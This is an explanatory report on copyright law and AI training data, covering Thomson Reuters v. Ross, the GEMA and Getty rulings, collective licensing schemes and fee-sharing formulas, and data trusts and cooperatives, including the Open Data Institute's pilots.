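The first federal appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training came in a case about a search engine. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Westlaw's editors write *headnotes*, short statements of the points of law in a judgment, and link each one to the passage it summarises. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a rival. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Thomson Reuters refused Ross's request to license Westlaw's content for training, and Ross then bought training material from a third party.

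Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for a unanimous Third Circuit panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes the material used to train Ross's system. A contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, which it labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's system was therefore learning the judgement of Westlaw's editors about which passage answers which question. That makes the material closer to the human feedback used in post-training than to a crawl of the open web.

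In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the dispute in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* for a jury. In February 2025, after studying the material again, he reversed himself (Bibas, 2025). The nature of the work and the amount used favoured Ross, because headnotes are not very creative and Ross's users never saw them. Purpose and market effect favoured Thomson Reuters, and they outweighed the other two factors. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reported that Bibas counted harm to a market that Thomson Reuters might enter later, holding that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough".

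The Third Circuit affirmed his decision on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, to compete directly. The evidence of competition was unusually clear. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped customers would treat it as a substitute, and some law firms switched.

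The ruling was much narrower than some reports made it sound. TechSpot (2026) claimed in its headline that training an AI on "someone else's editorial work isn't fair use", but the court laid down no such rule. It wrote that Ross's system was "not a generative AI", since it only returned passages from existing judgments and created no new expression. The ruling concerned 2,243 headnotes. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 that closely resembled the corresponding memo question, and Bibas kept those where he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that its contractors had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for their copying. The appeal also came before the case had finished, so the court upheld only a partial judgment and had no final remedy to review.

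Lawyers disagree about how widely the court's reasoning will apply. Madigan (2026), of the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, takes the view in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test the ruling almost immediately in pending AI suits. The ruling seems most relevant to products that do the same job as their sources, such as a chatbot that uses newspapers' reporting to answer questions about the news. It helps a novelist less, because a general-purpose model is not a substitute for her book as Ross was for Westlaw. The ruling binds only the federal trial courts of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, while the largest AI suits are in California and New York.

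Under the *merger* doctrine, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be put in only a few ways, since protecting the wording would amount to owning the idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong. A headnote has to state a rule of law accurately in a few hundred characters, and Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language, so they have little choice of wording. The objection is somewhat weaker here, however, since Bibas picked the 2,243 headnotes partly because the memo questions taken from them read so unlike the judgments.

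Ross asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the court had refused the day before and that Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, which the justices can decline to do.

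| Point in dispute | Bartz | Kadrey | Ross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did training serve a new purpose? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do lost fees for training licences count as harm? | No | No | Yes, in the trial court |
| Do competing works written by the model count? | No | Yes, if authors prove it | Did not arise |
| How did the judge treat downloads from pirate sites? | As infringement in their own right | As part of the training they served | Did not arise |

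The disagreement over licence fees may matter most to the arrangements compared here. If courts count lost fees as harm, every new licensing deal, including those signed by news agencies and Reddit, becomes evidence against developers who train without a licence. Thomson Reuters made this argument on appeal, according to *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, a preview of the ruling by the law firm Stevens & Lee. The objection that the argument is circular is sound when no licensing market exists, but weaker once buyers and sellers are trading. In 1994 the federal appeals court in New York counted lost licence fees against Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles, because a working system for selling permission already existed.

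### Does a model contain copies of the works?

If a model is itself a copy of some of the works it was trained on, anyone who hosts or distributes it is copying those works again, wherever the training took place. A court could then treat the model like a warehouse of pirated books. If the model is not a copy, copyright owners can challenge only the copying done during training and particular outputs. European courts have faced this question more directly than American ones.

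GEMA, the German collective management organisation for music, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs, including Kristina Bach's *Atemlos*. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models hold statistical patterns, not particular texts, and that users are responsible for the answers to their prompts.

The Munich regional court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. The lyrics in the model's outputs were too long and too close to the originals to be a coincidence, so the judges inferred that the model had memorised them. They held that a text fixed in a model's weights is a reproduction under EU and German law, even though it is stored only as numbers, because a copy can be in a form that people need a machine to perceive. They also held that the text and data mining exception did not apply, because it covers copies made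 to prepare for analysis, such as converting a text to another format, whereas keeping a song in the model serves no analysis and reduces the songwriter's income. The judges held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics in its models and reproducing them, to disclose information about its use of them, and to pay damages. It did not order OpenAI to delete a model. It is unclear how a developer could stop storing the lyrics without retraining the model, because blocking them in the output would leave the weights unchanged. OpenAI said it disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

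A week earlier, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it could not show that any training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. The remaining claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there.

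Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy need not be a physical object, so software could qualify. But she held that it must at some point have contained a copy of the work. She found that training on Getty's photographs had altered Stable Diffusion's weights, but that the weights had never contained copies of them. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over images with its watermarks that early versions of the model generated. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of infringing copies.

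The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. In the Munich case, the model had output the lyrics almost word for word. In London, Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy without storing anything, because making it had involved copying. It did not argue that the weights stored its photographs. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that models memorise some works and not others, so each court could be right about the works before it. An owner would then have to prove memorisation work by work, which is feasible for a famous song that appears on thousands of web pages but probably hopeless for the baker's essay.

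If the London ruling stands, a developer can train a model abroad, in a country whose law suits it, and then offer the model in Britain without infringing British copyright, unless the model has memorised copyrighted work.

EU law may yet move away from the Munich court's reading. In April 2025 a Hungarian court sent the EU Court of Justice its first questions about generative AI and copyright. The news publisher Like Company had complained that Google's chatbot summarised one of its articles. The Hungarian court asked whether displaying text that partly matches a press article counts as communicating it to the public, whether training counts as reproduction and, if so, whether the text and data mining exception covers it, and whether the provider is responsible when a user's prompt produces the matching text. EU national courts, including those in Munich, must follow the Court of Justice's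 interpretation.

### The combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

A case in New York could bring these arguments together. In 2025 a federal panel combined a dozen suits by newspapers and authors, including the New York Times and the Authors Guild, before Judge Sidney Stein. Unlike the writers in *Bartz*, these plaintiffs complain about both training and outputs. The Times has produced examples of ChatGPT repeating long passages from its articles. In October 2025, after reading a detailed ChatGPT summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, Stein let the authors go ahead with a claim that ChatGPT's summaries can infringe too.

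Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) noted that the Ross case might carry limited weight here, because Bibas said that "only non-generative AI is before me today". The Texaco ruling may count for more, since Stein's court has to follow it. The suits were still pending in November 2026, almost three years after the Times sued. That month, Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* discussed the outside parties filing briefs in them.

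### What courts can settle about control

A court can decide whether a particular act of copying was lawful and what the copier owes. If the Supreme Court took the Ross case, or an appeals court ruled in a chatbot case, developers would know better what they may collect without permission. That would change the bargaining position of every publisher, licensing body or trust that negotiates with them. When the law is uncertain, a developer may pay for a licence mainly to avoid being sued, and a firm ruling of fair use would remove that reason to pay.

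Even a firm ruling against fair use would leave most contributors with little. For works first published in the United States, an owner generally has to register the copyright before suing, and must have done so before the infringement to claim damages without proving a loss. The baker never registered her essay. Her actual loss from its use in training is close to zero, and no lawyer would take the case. People whose personal data, ratings or conversations were used to train a model have no copyright claim over those facts and judgements.

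Litigation is also slow compared with the technology. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross had shut down by early 2021, so the appeals court was ruling on a product that had been off the market for more than five years. Bartz moved much faster, but the payment was for past downloads, so an entrant can use the amount only to estimate what piracy may cost.

Courts also can't easily set rules for future use, even when the parties want them to. Martínez-Olguín contrasted the Bartz settlement with one that Google had negotiated over its scanning of library books. Under that agreement, Google could have sold access to millions of books unless their owners objected, and would have shared the revenue with the owners. Judge Denny Chin rejected it in 2011 because it would have released Google from liability for future acts and bound owners who had never come forward. He thought Congress should decide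 who looks after unclaimed books, and on what terms.

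## How would collective licensing of training data work?

Collective licensing societies began in the 19th century, mainly in music. A radio station that broadcasts hundreds of songs a day still relies on them because it could not negotiate over each one. Gervais and Finlay (2026) argue in *Collective Management* that AI developers need the same service, because the cost of separate agreements leads them to leave works out or copy them without paying. The paper is on the website of the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), a US organisation that sells such licences.

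### From the mandate to the payment

The process starts with a *mandate*, a rightsholder's permission for the society to act on their behalf. If the baker joins a writers' society, she can authorise it to license only the rights she still owns. If a magazine bought the copyright in some of her essays, the magazine has to give the mandate for those. An old mandate for photocopying may not cover AI, and Gervais and Finlay expect societies to need clearer mandates.

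The licence then lists the permitted uses, which can be any combination of training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on narrower data), retrieval (looking up documents when a user asks a question and passing them to the model) and prompts, as when an employee pastes an article into a chatbot. The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) has let its business customers put licensed works into prompts since May 2025, but according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they can do so only in tools that do not train on what users enter.

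A licence to copy works for training may also not cover the model's outputs. A developer could pay for the licence and still lose a case like GEMA's in Munich if its model reproduced a song's lyrics. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a two-part legal analysis, describes the difficulty of closing this gap. A licence that does cover outputs may authorise ones that compete with the works used for training.

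The fee can be a lump sum, a price per work or per token, or a share of the developer's revenue. Under a voluntary licence the two sides negotiate it, while under a statutory one a government body or tribunal usually makes the final decision. The type of fee affects developers differently. The Allen Institute gives its models away, so a revenue share would cost it nothing, but a price per token would cost it as much as it would cost a commercial company. Wolters Kluwer cites the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben's warning that upfront fees fall on developers at the wrong stage, before a model has earned anything.

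Next, the developer has to report what it used. A radio station can keep a list of songs, but a developer would have to record which works survived filtering and how often each appeared in training. In the Olmo team's example, that number can vary from zero to seven. If the copy of the sourdough essay came from a site that had republished it, a report listing web addresses would credit the wrong site, so the society would have to match the text itself. Gervais and Finlay accept that societies will need new databases to track and allocate uses by language models.

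Finally, the society deducts its costs and divides what is left. Its rules for doing this can matter more to a member than the size of the fee.

### Dividing one fund in three ways

Suppose a society has $100,000 to share among the baker, a novelist and a local newspaper. The baker has written 40 essays of 1,500 tokens each, the novelist 10 novels of 150,000 tokens, and the newspaper's staff 950 articles of 800 tokens.

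To measure influence, the society trains a small model on all three collections, then three more models, each with one collection left out. It tests how well each model predicts a sample of the answers that a commercial chatbot gave its users. If the error rises by 3 points without the baker's collection, 2 without the novelist's and 5 without the newspaper's, the society divides the fund in the ratio 3:2:5.

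| Rightsholder | Total tokens | Share by number of works | Share by length | Share by influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 60,000 | $4,000 | $2,586 | $30,000 |
| Novelist | 1,500,000 | $1,000 | $64,655 | $20,000 |
| Newspaper | 760,000 | $95,000 | $32,759 | $50,000 |

The novelist gets about 65 times as much when the society counts tokens instead of works. The baker does best under the influence test because, in this example, many users ask about bread. A sample of answers about local politics would favour the newspaper.

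Authors can also game each rule. If the society counts works and the novelist registers 30 chapters of each novel separately, her 10 works become 300 and her payment rises from $1,000 to $23,256. Counting tokens rewards authors for padding their texts, including with chatbot output. It also leaves open whether to count a text once or each time the developer trains on it. If the developer uses the baker's essays seven times and the other texts once, counting every use raises her share by length from $2,586 to $15,672.

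The influence test undervalues sources that overlap, though it sounds the fairest. Suppose the newspaper runs a baking column that covers the same material as the essays. Leaving out either one makes little difference, because the model can learn from the other. Under the test, neither would earn anything for baking, although a model trained without both would be bad at it.

The standard remedy in game theory is the *Shapley value*, which averages what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. Suppose baking is worth 10 points and either the baker or the newspaper is enough to supply it. Each comes before the other in half of the orders and adds 10 points in those, so each gets 5. But the exact calculation needs a model for every possible combination of members, which means 8 models for three members and more than a million for 20. A society with thousands of members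 would have to use an approximation, and nobody could check it against the exact answer.

### Who may refuse

*Response to CAIRG ‘Copyright and AI Consultation Paper’* (2025), a submission by the Australian collecting society Copyright Agency, distinguishes voluntary collective licences from statutory ones. Extended collective licences and mandatory collective management fall between the two.

| Type of licence | Whose works it covers | Can one rightsholder refuse? | Can the society refuse a developer? |
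|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Those of rightsholders who signed up | Yes, by not signing up | Yes |
| Extended | Members' works and similar works by non-members | Yes, but only by opting out | Yes |
| Mandatory collective management | All works in a category | No | Yes |
| Statutory | All works the law names | No | No |

A *voluntary* licence leaves copyright law as it is, but a developer that buys one still has no permission from rightsholders outside the society.

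An *extended* licence fills that gap by law. Once a substantial number of rightsholders in a category have authorised a society, its licence also covers the rest of the category. A novelist who has never heard of the society is therefore included by default until she objects. Google's rejected settlement over library books would have done something similar by court order.

Spain was the first EU country to try this for generative AI. It published a draft decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after strong opposition from authors' organisations. Wolters Kluwer identifies several problems with any similar scheme. A national licence is valid only in the country that adopts it, while developers collect data everywhere. A national scheme also cannot override the EU's text and data mining exception, so it could charge only for works whose owners had opted out of that exception.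 Authors who did not want their work used for AI would have to opt out twice, once from the exception and again from the licence. The Spanish draft also gave developers ten working days to stop using a work after its owner withdrew, but did not explain how to do that with a model already on the market.

A *statutory* licence gives developers the widest permission. Australia already has statutory licences for copying by schools and government, which Copyright Agency manages. A similar licence for AI training would have to comply with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The treaty allows exceptions only in certain special cases, and only if they do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. A licence to train on nearly everything may not be a special case. It is less likely to conflict with normal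 exploitation if it covers only copying for training, since one work in a huge dataset earns very little. Payment reduces the harm to authors' interests, but may not make up for losing any power to refuse. Wolters Kluwer concludes that a scheme narrow enough to comply would probably be too narrow to protect developers, which seems right unless governments agree to change the treaty.

### The licences on offer

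The CLA announced a training licence for text in spring 2025. It works with two organisations that, according to the National Law Review's *Could This be the Ai-nswer?* (2025), represent 4,500 publishers and have 125,000 writers as members. Large publishers were already making their own deals with AI companies, and the CLA wanted to include the "medium and long tail" of rightsholders who could not. The licence covers training, fine-tuning and retrieval, and rightsholders must opt in to it.

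The CLA first promised the licence for the third quarter of 2025. It missed that date and later said it was working towards a launch in 2026. On an undated page for businesses, the CLA announces the launch of what it calls the world's first voluntary collective licence for generative AI training. It promises developers an indemnity, meaning cover against some legal claims, but its description of the scheme lists no price or customers.

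In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center has added AI rights to the annual licences it sells to companies for internal use. Its *Addressing Responsible AI with Voluntary Collective Licensing* announced a separate AI Systems Training License for models that people outside the licensed organisation will use, which a chatbot developer would need. The announcement mentions neither fees nor buyers. In music, the Swedish society STIM announced a collective AI licence in September 2025, which it described as the world's first. The Council of the EU found through a questionnaire that licensing by collecting societies for AI training "remains rare" in the EU.

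Licensing is further along for workplace prompts than for training. Copyright Agency's *Collective licensing for AI* (2026) reports that the agency's customers have been able to use news articles in prompts since May 2025, and that it planned to add other works, such as journal articles, in mid-2026. The agency was still consulting its members about training. In 2026 it and the CLA agreed to let each other's business and public-sector customers use both catalogues in workplace AI tools.

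Using articles in prompts is probably easier to license than training, because the buyers are existing customers who pay to copy articles and don't want to be sued. A frontier developer may already have the text and may expect a court to find that its training is fair use. Until that changes, it has little reason to pay a collecting society for a partial catalogue.

### Proposals in Europe, India and Australia

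The European Parliament backed the voluntary model on 10 March 2026, by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions. Its non-binding resolution asks the European Commission to help set up collective licences sector by sector. According to its *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), individual creators and small companies should have access to these licences, and developers must respect a refusal. The Parliament opposed letting AI companies buy a global training licence for a flat fee. It also wanted the EU's intellectual property office to keep a list of opt-outs and developers to face stricter disclosure duties.

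The committee draft behind the resolution, the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), suggests that for uses of news beyond training, such as retrieval, the law could presume that a society represents publishers and journalists unless they choose to license individually. This would be less voluntary than the draft's other proposals and would come close to an extended licence. The draft also includes a request that the Commission look for a way to pay for past training. The Commission planned to start reviewing the relevant directive no earlier than June 2026.

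India considered a statutory licence that would have let developers train on copyright works without permission. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of rightsholders' groups that opposes such schemes, wrote in November 2026 that India had not proceeded after objections from the US government, creators and the technology sector. The licence would have protected technology companies from lawsuits, but the Indian technology association Nasscom had warned that legislation might displace "commercial arrangements that are quietly working".

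Australia's government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control" (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026). Two months later, Senator David Pocock tabled leaked consultation papers that appeared to conflict with this position.

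Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options in the government papers. Under one, a company that had signed deals with enough rightsholders could also train on any other Australian material whose owners had not protected it. Under the other, companies would sign with collecting societies, whose licences would also cover non-members in the same industry. Under both, creators would have to "digitally protect" their work to opt out. In another version, reported later, AI companies would pay into a central fund for creators. The government had not published draft legislation by early November.

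Supporters of a collective licensing scheme argue it could reach authors whom direct deals miss. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* predicts that such a scheme would bring more money to a broader pool of creators, and compares the scheme with Australia's earlier changes to copyright for photocopiers and the internet. AI companies say negotiating with creators one by one is impractical. An OpenAI executive reportedly said the company was not ready to discuss training models in Australia while the copyright barriers remained.

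Opponents object mainly to the change of default. In a letter dated 19 October and published by the News/Media Alliance (2026), a coalition of rightsholders called the proposals a broad text and data mining exception "in all but name". The Digital Creators Coalition argued that the proposals would breach Australia's trade agreement with the United States and that a fund would pay creators a tiny fraction of what their work is worth. In November the music society APRA started a public campaign called "Not theirs to take", according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026).

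Rod Sims, a former chair of Australia's competition regulator who led the design of the country's news bargaining code, warned that Australia could become a "tax haven" for AI companies. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) reports that he also raised the possibility of a constitutional challenge, because the government may acquire property only "on just terms". He wants AI companies to negotiate or go to court, and says they would need to deal with far fewer suppliers than the supermarkets Coles and Woolworths do.

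The supermarket comparison works for publishers and record companies but not for the many people who write web pages, and Sims's count of suppliers makes sense only if developers leave those people out. He also mentions Spotify as a company that manages to negotiate, but Spotify gets much of its music through large record companies and collecting societies, so the example supports collective licensing at least as well as it supports individual deals.

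### Authors outside the societies

The most serious objection is that existing societies represent few of the people whose writing is in the training data. Their members are mostly published authors, journalists, musicians and their publishers. Most people who write forum posts, product reviews or code have never joined a society, and many would not know which one to join. A lawyer for the CLA told a UK Parliament committee that a wide group of creators could not yet reach the licensing market.

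Gervais and Finlay reply that collective licensing is most useful when works and rightsholders are too numerous for separate deals. Their example is a developer that trains on millions of books and buys a blanket licence from a society of authors and publishers. This is persuasive for books, which have known authors, publishers and ISBNs, but it doesn't answer the objection for the open web, because the society must first find people and persuade them to join. Extended licences would skip that step, but Gervais and Finlay leave them outside the scope of their paper.

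An extended licence would cover the baker's essay without her joining the society, but would give her little say over it. The society would negotiate her price, choose the formula for sharing the fee and hold her money until she claimed it. If unclaimed money went to members, the society would have a reason not to look hard for her. An extended licence also requires a society that already represents a substantial number of people in the category, and no such society exists for people who write web pages.

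The second complaint, that payments would be tiny, follows partly from arithmetic. If the writers' society behind the CLA licence divided £10 million a year from a developer equally among its 125,000 members, each would get £80 before costs. Gervais and Finlay point out that societies exist to handle sums too small for individual contracts. A society that already pays a member for photocopying can add a few pounds for AI at little extra cost, but finding a writer who is not a member can cost more than the payment. At the *Bartz* settlement's cost per work, notifying the baker would cost roughly 200 times what her essay would earn from a $1 billion fund divided in proportion to length.

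Wolters Kluwer suggests building automated licensing systems instead of new legal regimes. Its model is online advertising, which already processes billions of very small transactions a day. Automated licensing could make small payments cheaper to process if someone first recorded who owns each work.

Gervais and Finlay want societies to develop protocols that fit the way models are trained, but they do not propose a method for measuring influence. A society could instead pay by length or number of works, but its members would have to agree on a rule that, as in the example above, could multiply one member's payment by 65 at another's expense.

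Collective licensing also risks creating monopolies. A society that controlled the rights to nearly all novels could overcharge developers, or refuse a small one while licensing its larger rival. Gervais and Finlay do not discuss this risk directly, but they ask societies to explain how they collect and distribute money, keep administrative costs low and treat rightsholders equitably, which would protect members more than buyers. Governments have usually protected buyers by regulating prices. In the United States, the music societies ASCAP and BMI have operated since 1941 under antitrust settlements, and a federal judge can set the fee when either society cannot agree on one with a customer.

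Collecting societies that offer voluntary training licences are currently more likely to have too little power in negotiations than too much. Wolters Kluwer argues that they lack bargaining power against major AI companies, which can make deals directly with the largest content owners. Each such deal can make a society's catalogue less attractive. An extended or mandatory licence would strengthen the society's position considerably, because developers could no longer get the same works for free by ignoring it. This would also increase the need for price control.

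## What is a data trust, and what did the pilots show?

A data trust, like a collecting society, can sell licences on behalf of a large group, but its independent trustees must also be ready to refuse a deal that would be bad for that group. The idea entered British policy in 2017 through a government report on the AI industry, according to *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance*. People have since used the name for quite different bodies, many of which are not legally trusts.

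### How a trust works

In an ordinary trust, a *settlor* hands property to a *trustee*, who must manage it for a *beneficiary*. A grandmother might leave a house to her solicitor on trust for two grandchildren. The solicitor becomes the legal owner of the house and can let or sell it, but he may not keep the rent or sell the house cheaply to a friend. If he does, the grandchildren can ask a court to make him repay the money or to replace him.

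Suppose the baker and 3,000 other food writers set up a trust for their essays. Each writer, as a settlor, transfers her right to license her essays for AI training. A deed sets out what the trustees may do with these rights. It might, for instance, allow them to license the essays only to developers who accept an outside audit. The trustees then negotiate with developers, refuse some, sue those who copy without permission, and pay out what they collect to the writers, who are the beneficiaries as well as the settlors.

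The trustees owe the writers a fiduciary duty, which Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, call the highest obligation one party can owe another. Parties to an ordinary contract may pursue their own interests, but a trustee could not, for example, take consultancy fees from a developer that wanted a licence.

The duty of loyalty does not settle what trustees should do when the beneficiaries disagree. Half the food writers may want money while the other half want to keep their work out of AI. English courts have usually taken beneficiaries' interests to mean their financial interests. In 1984 a judge ruled that trustees of the mineworkers' pension fund could not use union policy as a reason to refuse investments abroad or in fuels that competed with coal. By the same logic, if the trust deed doesn't cover such disagreements, trustees might have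 to accept a high offer from a developer whom many of the writers dislike.

### What the trustees can hold

The food writers' trust is legally simple because copyright is property. Data as such probably isn't property, which Mills & Reeve's *Structure of a data trust* gives as a reason a traditional trust cannot hold it. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 lets English courts recognise new kinds of digital property, but Parliament passed it mainly with crypto-tokens in mind. Only one person at a time can control a token, whereas any number of people can hold the same table of facts.

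The usual way around this is for the trust to hold people's rights over their data, such as the GDPR rights to erase it or object to its use, instead of the data itself. A trustee who could exercise those rights for 100,000 chatbot users might object on behalf of all of them at once to training on their conversations, which a developer would notice. But it is unclear whether people can hand such rights over to a trustee. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021), written for GPAI, an international partnership of governments, reviews the law in 11 jurisdictions and lists this as an open question.

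### The case for many trusts

The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence made the best-known case for trusts of this kind in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019). They argue that data rights are weak when each person has to use them alone, and that a professional trustee could use the rights of many people together.

People also differ in how they want their data shared. One patient might share her medical records with any serious researcher, while another might share them only with public hospitals. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore want a variety of trusts, some publicly funded and some privately funded, each with its own terms. People would choose the trust that suited them and could switch if they were dissatisfied.

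This would keep trustees attentive but weaken their bargaining position with developers. If ten trusts each held a tenth of all food writing, a developer could buy from the most accommodating one and ignore the rest. A single trust would be harder to ignore, but a writer who disagreed with its trustees would have no other trust to join.

In *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, Bunting and Lansdell (2019) doubt that a duty of loyalty makes trustees' decisions much simpler. Even volunteers who chose the same trust will disagree about whether a particular use fits its purpose. Some uses will also affect outsiders, as when a woman's genetic data reveals something about a brother who never joined.

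### Cooperatives

The members of a data cooperative run it themselves. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) defines one as an organisation whose members own it, contribute data voluntarily and typically have one vote each. It distinguishes this from a data union, which concentrates on getting better terms from an outside company.

A cooperative's leaders also owe their members a fiduciary duty, so the main difference from a trust is who decides. In a cooperative, the food writers could vote on each licence or elect a board to handle licensing. In a trust, the trustees would decide within the limits of the deed. Cooperatives need members to take part, and Mendonça and colleagues list engagement among the main difficulties cooperatives face, along with coordination and growth. When members' interests differ widely, Bunting and Lansdell expect those with the most power,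 the strongest motives or the best information to dominate the voting.

The name "data trust" is not a reliable guide to how an organisation works. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) describes the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative that artists formed in 2023 when their gallery dissolved. Each studio keeps its own archive, with copies on the other members' machines, and the members vote every quarter on who looks after the system. Mendonça and colleagues' paper gives the example of the Mayo Clinic's "data trust", a system that the large American medical institution set up to manage its own patients' data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) treats trusts, cooperatives and contracts as alternatives and advises people to agree on a purpose before choosing among them.

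### EU rules for data intermediaries

EU law regulates bodies like these but does not require them to be trusts. The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, requires a service that connects people who have data with people who want it to notify a national authority. The owner must run the service through a separate legal entity, and the service may not use the data for its own purposes. A cloud company therefore cannot run a data exchange and train its own models on the data exchanged there. A service that helps individuals exercise their rights must act in their best interests, which comes close to a fiduciary duty.

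The Act is poorly suited to training data. It excludes services that focus on copyright-protected content, so the food writers' trust would probably fall outside it. It also excludes services that combine or enrich data and license the result without creating a commercial relationship between the data's holders and its users. Suppliers of training sets do roughly this.

A trust for chatbot conversations might qualify. But people who authorised a trustee to act for them would keep their GDPR rights and could change their minds, so the trustee could not promise a developer that the data would stay available.

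In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening these rules as part of the Digital Omnibus. Registration would become voluntary, and a service could share a legal entity with its owner's other business as long as the two operated separately. These changes would make an intermediary cheaper to start, but they would also weaken the guarantee of neutrality that mainly distinguishes it from a data broker.

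### The Open Data Institute's pilots

Seven British projects have tried out parts of the idea. Only the last of them is known to have supplied data for training models.

| Project | Period | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife trade | Dec 2018 to Mar 2019 | Photographs, shipping invoices, sensor recordings | Recommendations for a trust |
| Food waste | Dec 2018 to Mar 2019 | Companies' records of waste | Benefits unclear |
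| Greenwich | Dec 2018 to Mar 2019 | Parking, vehicle charging, heating | Recommendations for a trust |
| Brixham | From 2022 | Local data about a fishing town | None apparent |
| Born in Scotland | From 2022 | Records of mothers and children | Explanatory material |
| General Practice | From 2022 | Family doctors' records | Research and a proposed charity |
| Serpentine Choral Data Trust | 2024 | Recordings of 15 choirs | Dataset and trained models |

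The Open Data Institute (ODI) ran the first three data trust pilots with government money, and they ended on 31 March 2019. The ODI called them pilots but thought of them as "alphas", early versions that its staff hoped would show what organisations needed. They lasted a few months, which was long enough to interview people and sketch a design but not to run a trust.

The wildlife pilot came closest to AI training. Conservation researchers around the world have photographs that could train phone software to help border officers recognise illegal animal products. The researchers had collected the photographs for science, and app developers wanted to use them to build apps. The ODI thought independent trustees could help with these conflicting interests. One participant told interviewers that general rules would settle many requests, but somebody who understood both the data and the purpose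 would have to decide the unclear cases.

The Open Data Institute described a second idea, which was to train software on camera-trap pictures and sound recordings so that it could send live alerts. The immediate opportunity here turned out to be free storage from cloud companies, and Bunting and Lansdell found it unclear what a trust would add.

In the food waste pilot, the ODI worked with the charity WRAP to see whether manufacturers and retailers would share figures on what they threw away. Tech Monitor (2019) reported that too few of them could spare the time to take part. Some sharing schemes already existed, and the pilot could not establish that a trust's benefits would exceed its costs. The Greenwich pilot looked at parking for coaches and electric cars, and at sensors that would control the communal heating in a block of council flats.

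In all three pilots, many data holders wanted to control exactly how others used the data. Bunting and Lansdell warn that a trust with too many vetoes will get nothing done, while one with too much freedom will lose its members' confidence. They left that balance for later because none of the pilots had yet settled its purpose and values.

Lawyers who assessed the pilots for the ODI identified four obstacles. Personal data needs a new legal basis if people did not agree to this kind of sharing when they supplied it. Data may contain confidential information or other people's intellectual property, and the provider may have promised a third party not to share it. A trust can check for these problems when it gathers material from a handful of partners, but it cannot check each item when it gathers material from millions of websites.

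The ODI also concluded that UK trust law was "inappropriate" for data trusts, according to Pinsent Masons, one of the law firms involved. The ODI looked instead to bodies such as trust ports, British harbours that independent boards run for several groups of users. One reason, according to Bunting and Lansdell, is that a traditional trustee has discretion within limits that the settlor sets, whereas the boards in these pilots would have had to balance the interests of data providers, data users and the public.

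Delacroix and Lawrence disagree with the ODI about trust law, and they also have a different institution in mind. The ODI wanted to help organisations share data with one another, whereas Delacroix and Lawrence want to give individuals more power against organisations. A trustee with undivided loyalty makes more sense for that second purpose.

The economic evidence from the pilots is thin. London Economics' *Independent assessment of the Open Data Institute’s work on data trusts* (2019) based the case for government support on productivity and AI innovation, and discussed market failures that trusts might correct. No trust was operating yet, so the assessment could not measure effects on sharing or innovation. Pinsent Masons also asked who would pay a non-profit trust's running costs in the long term.

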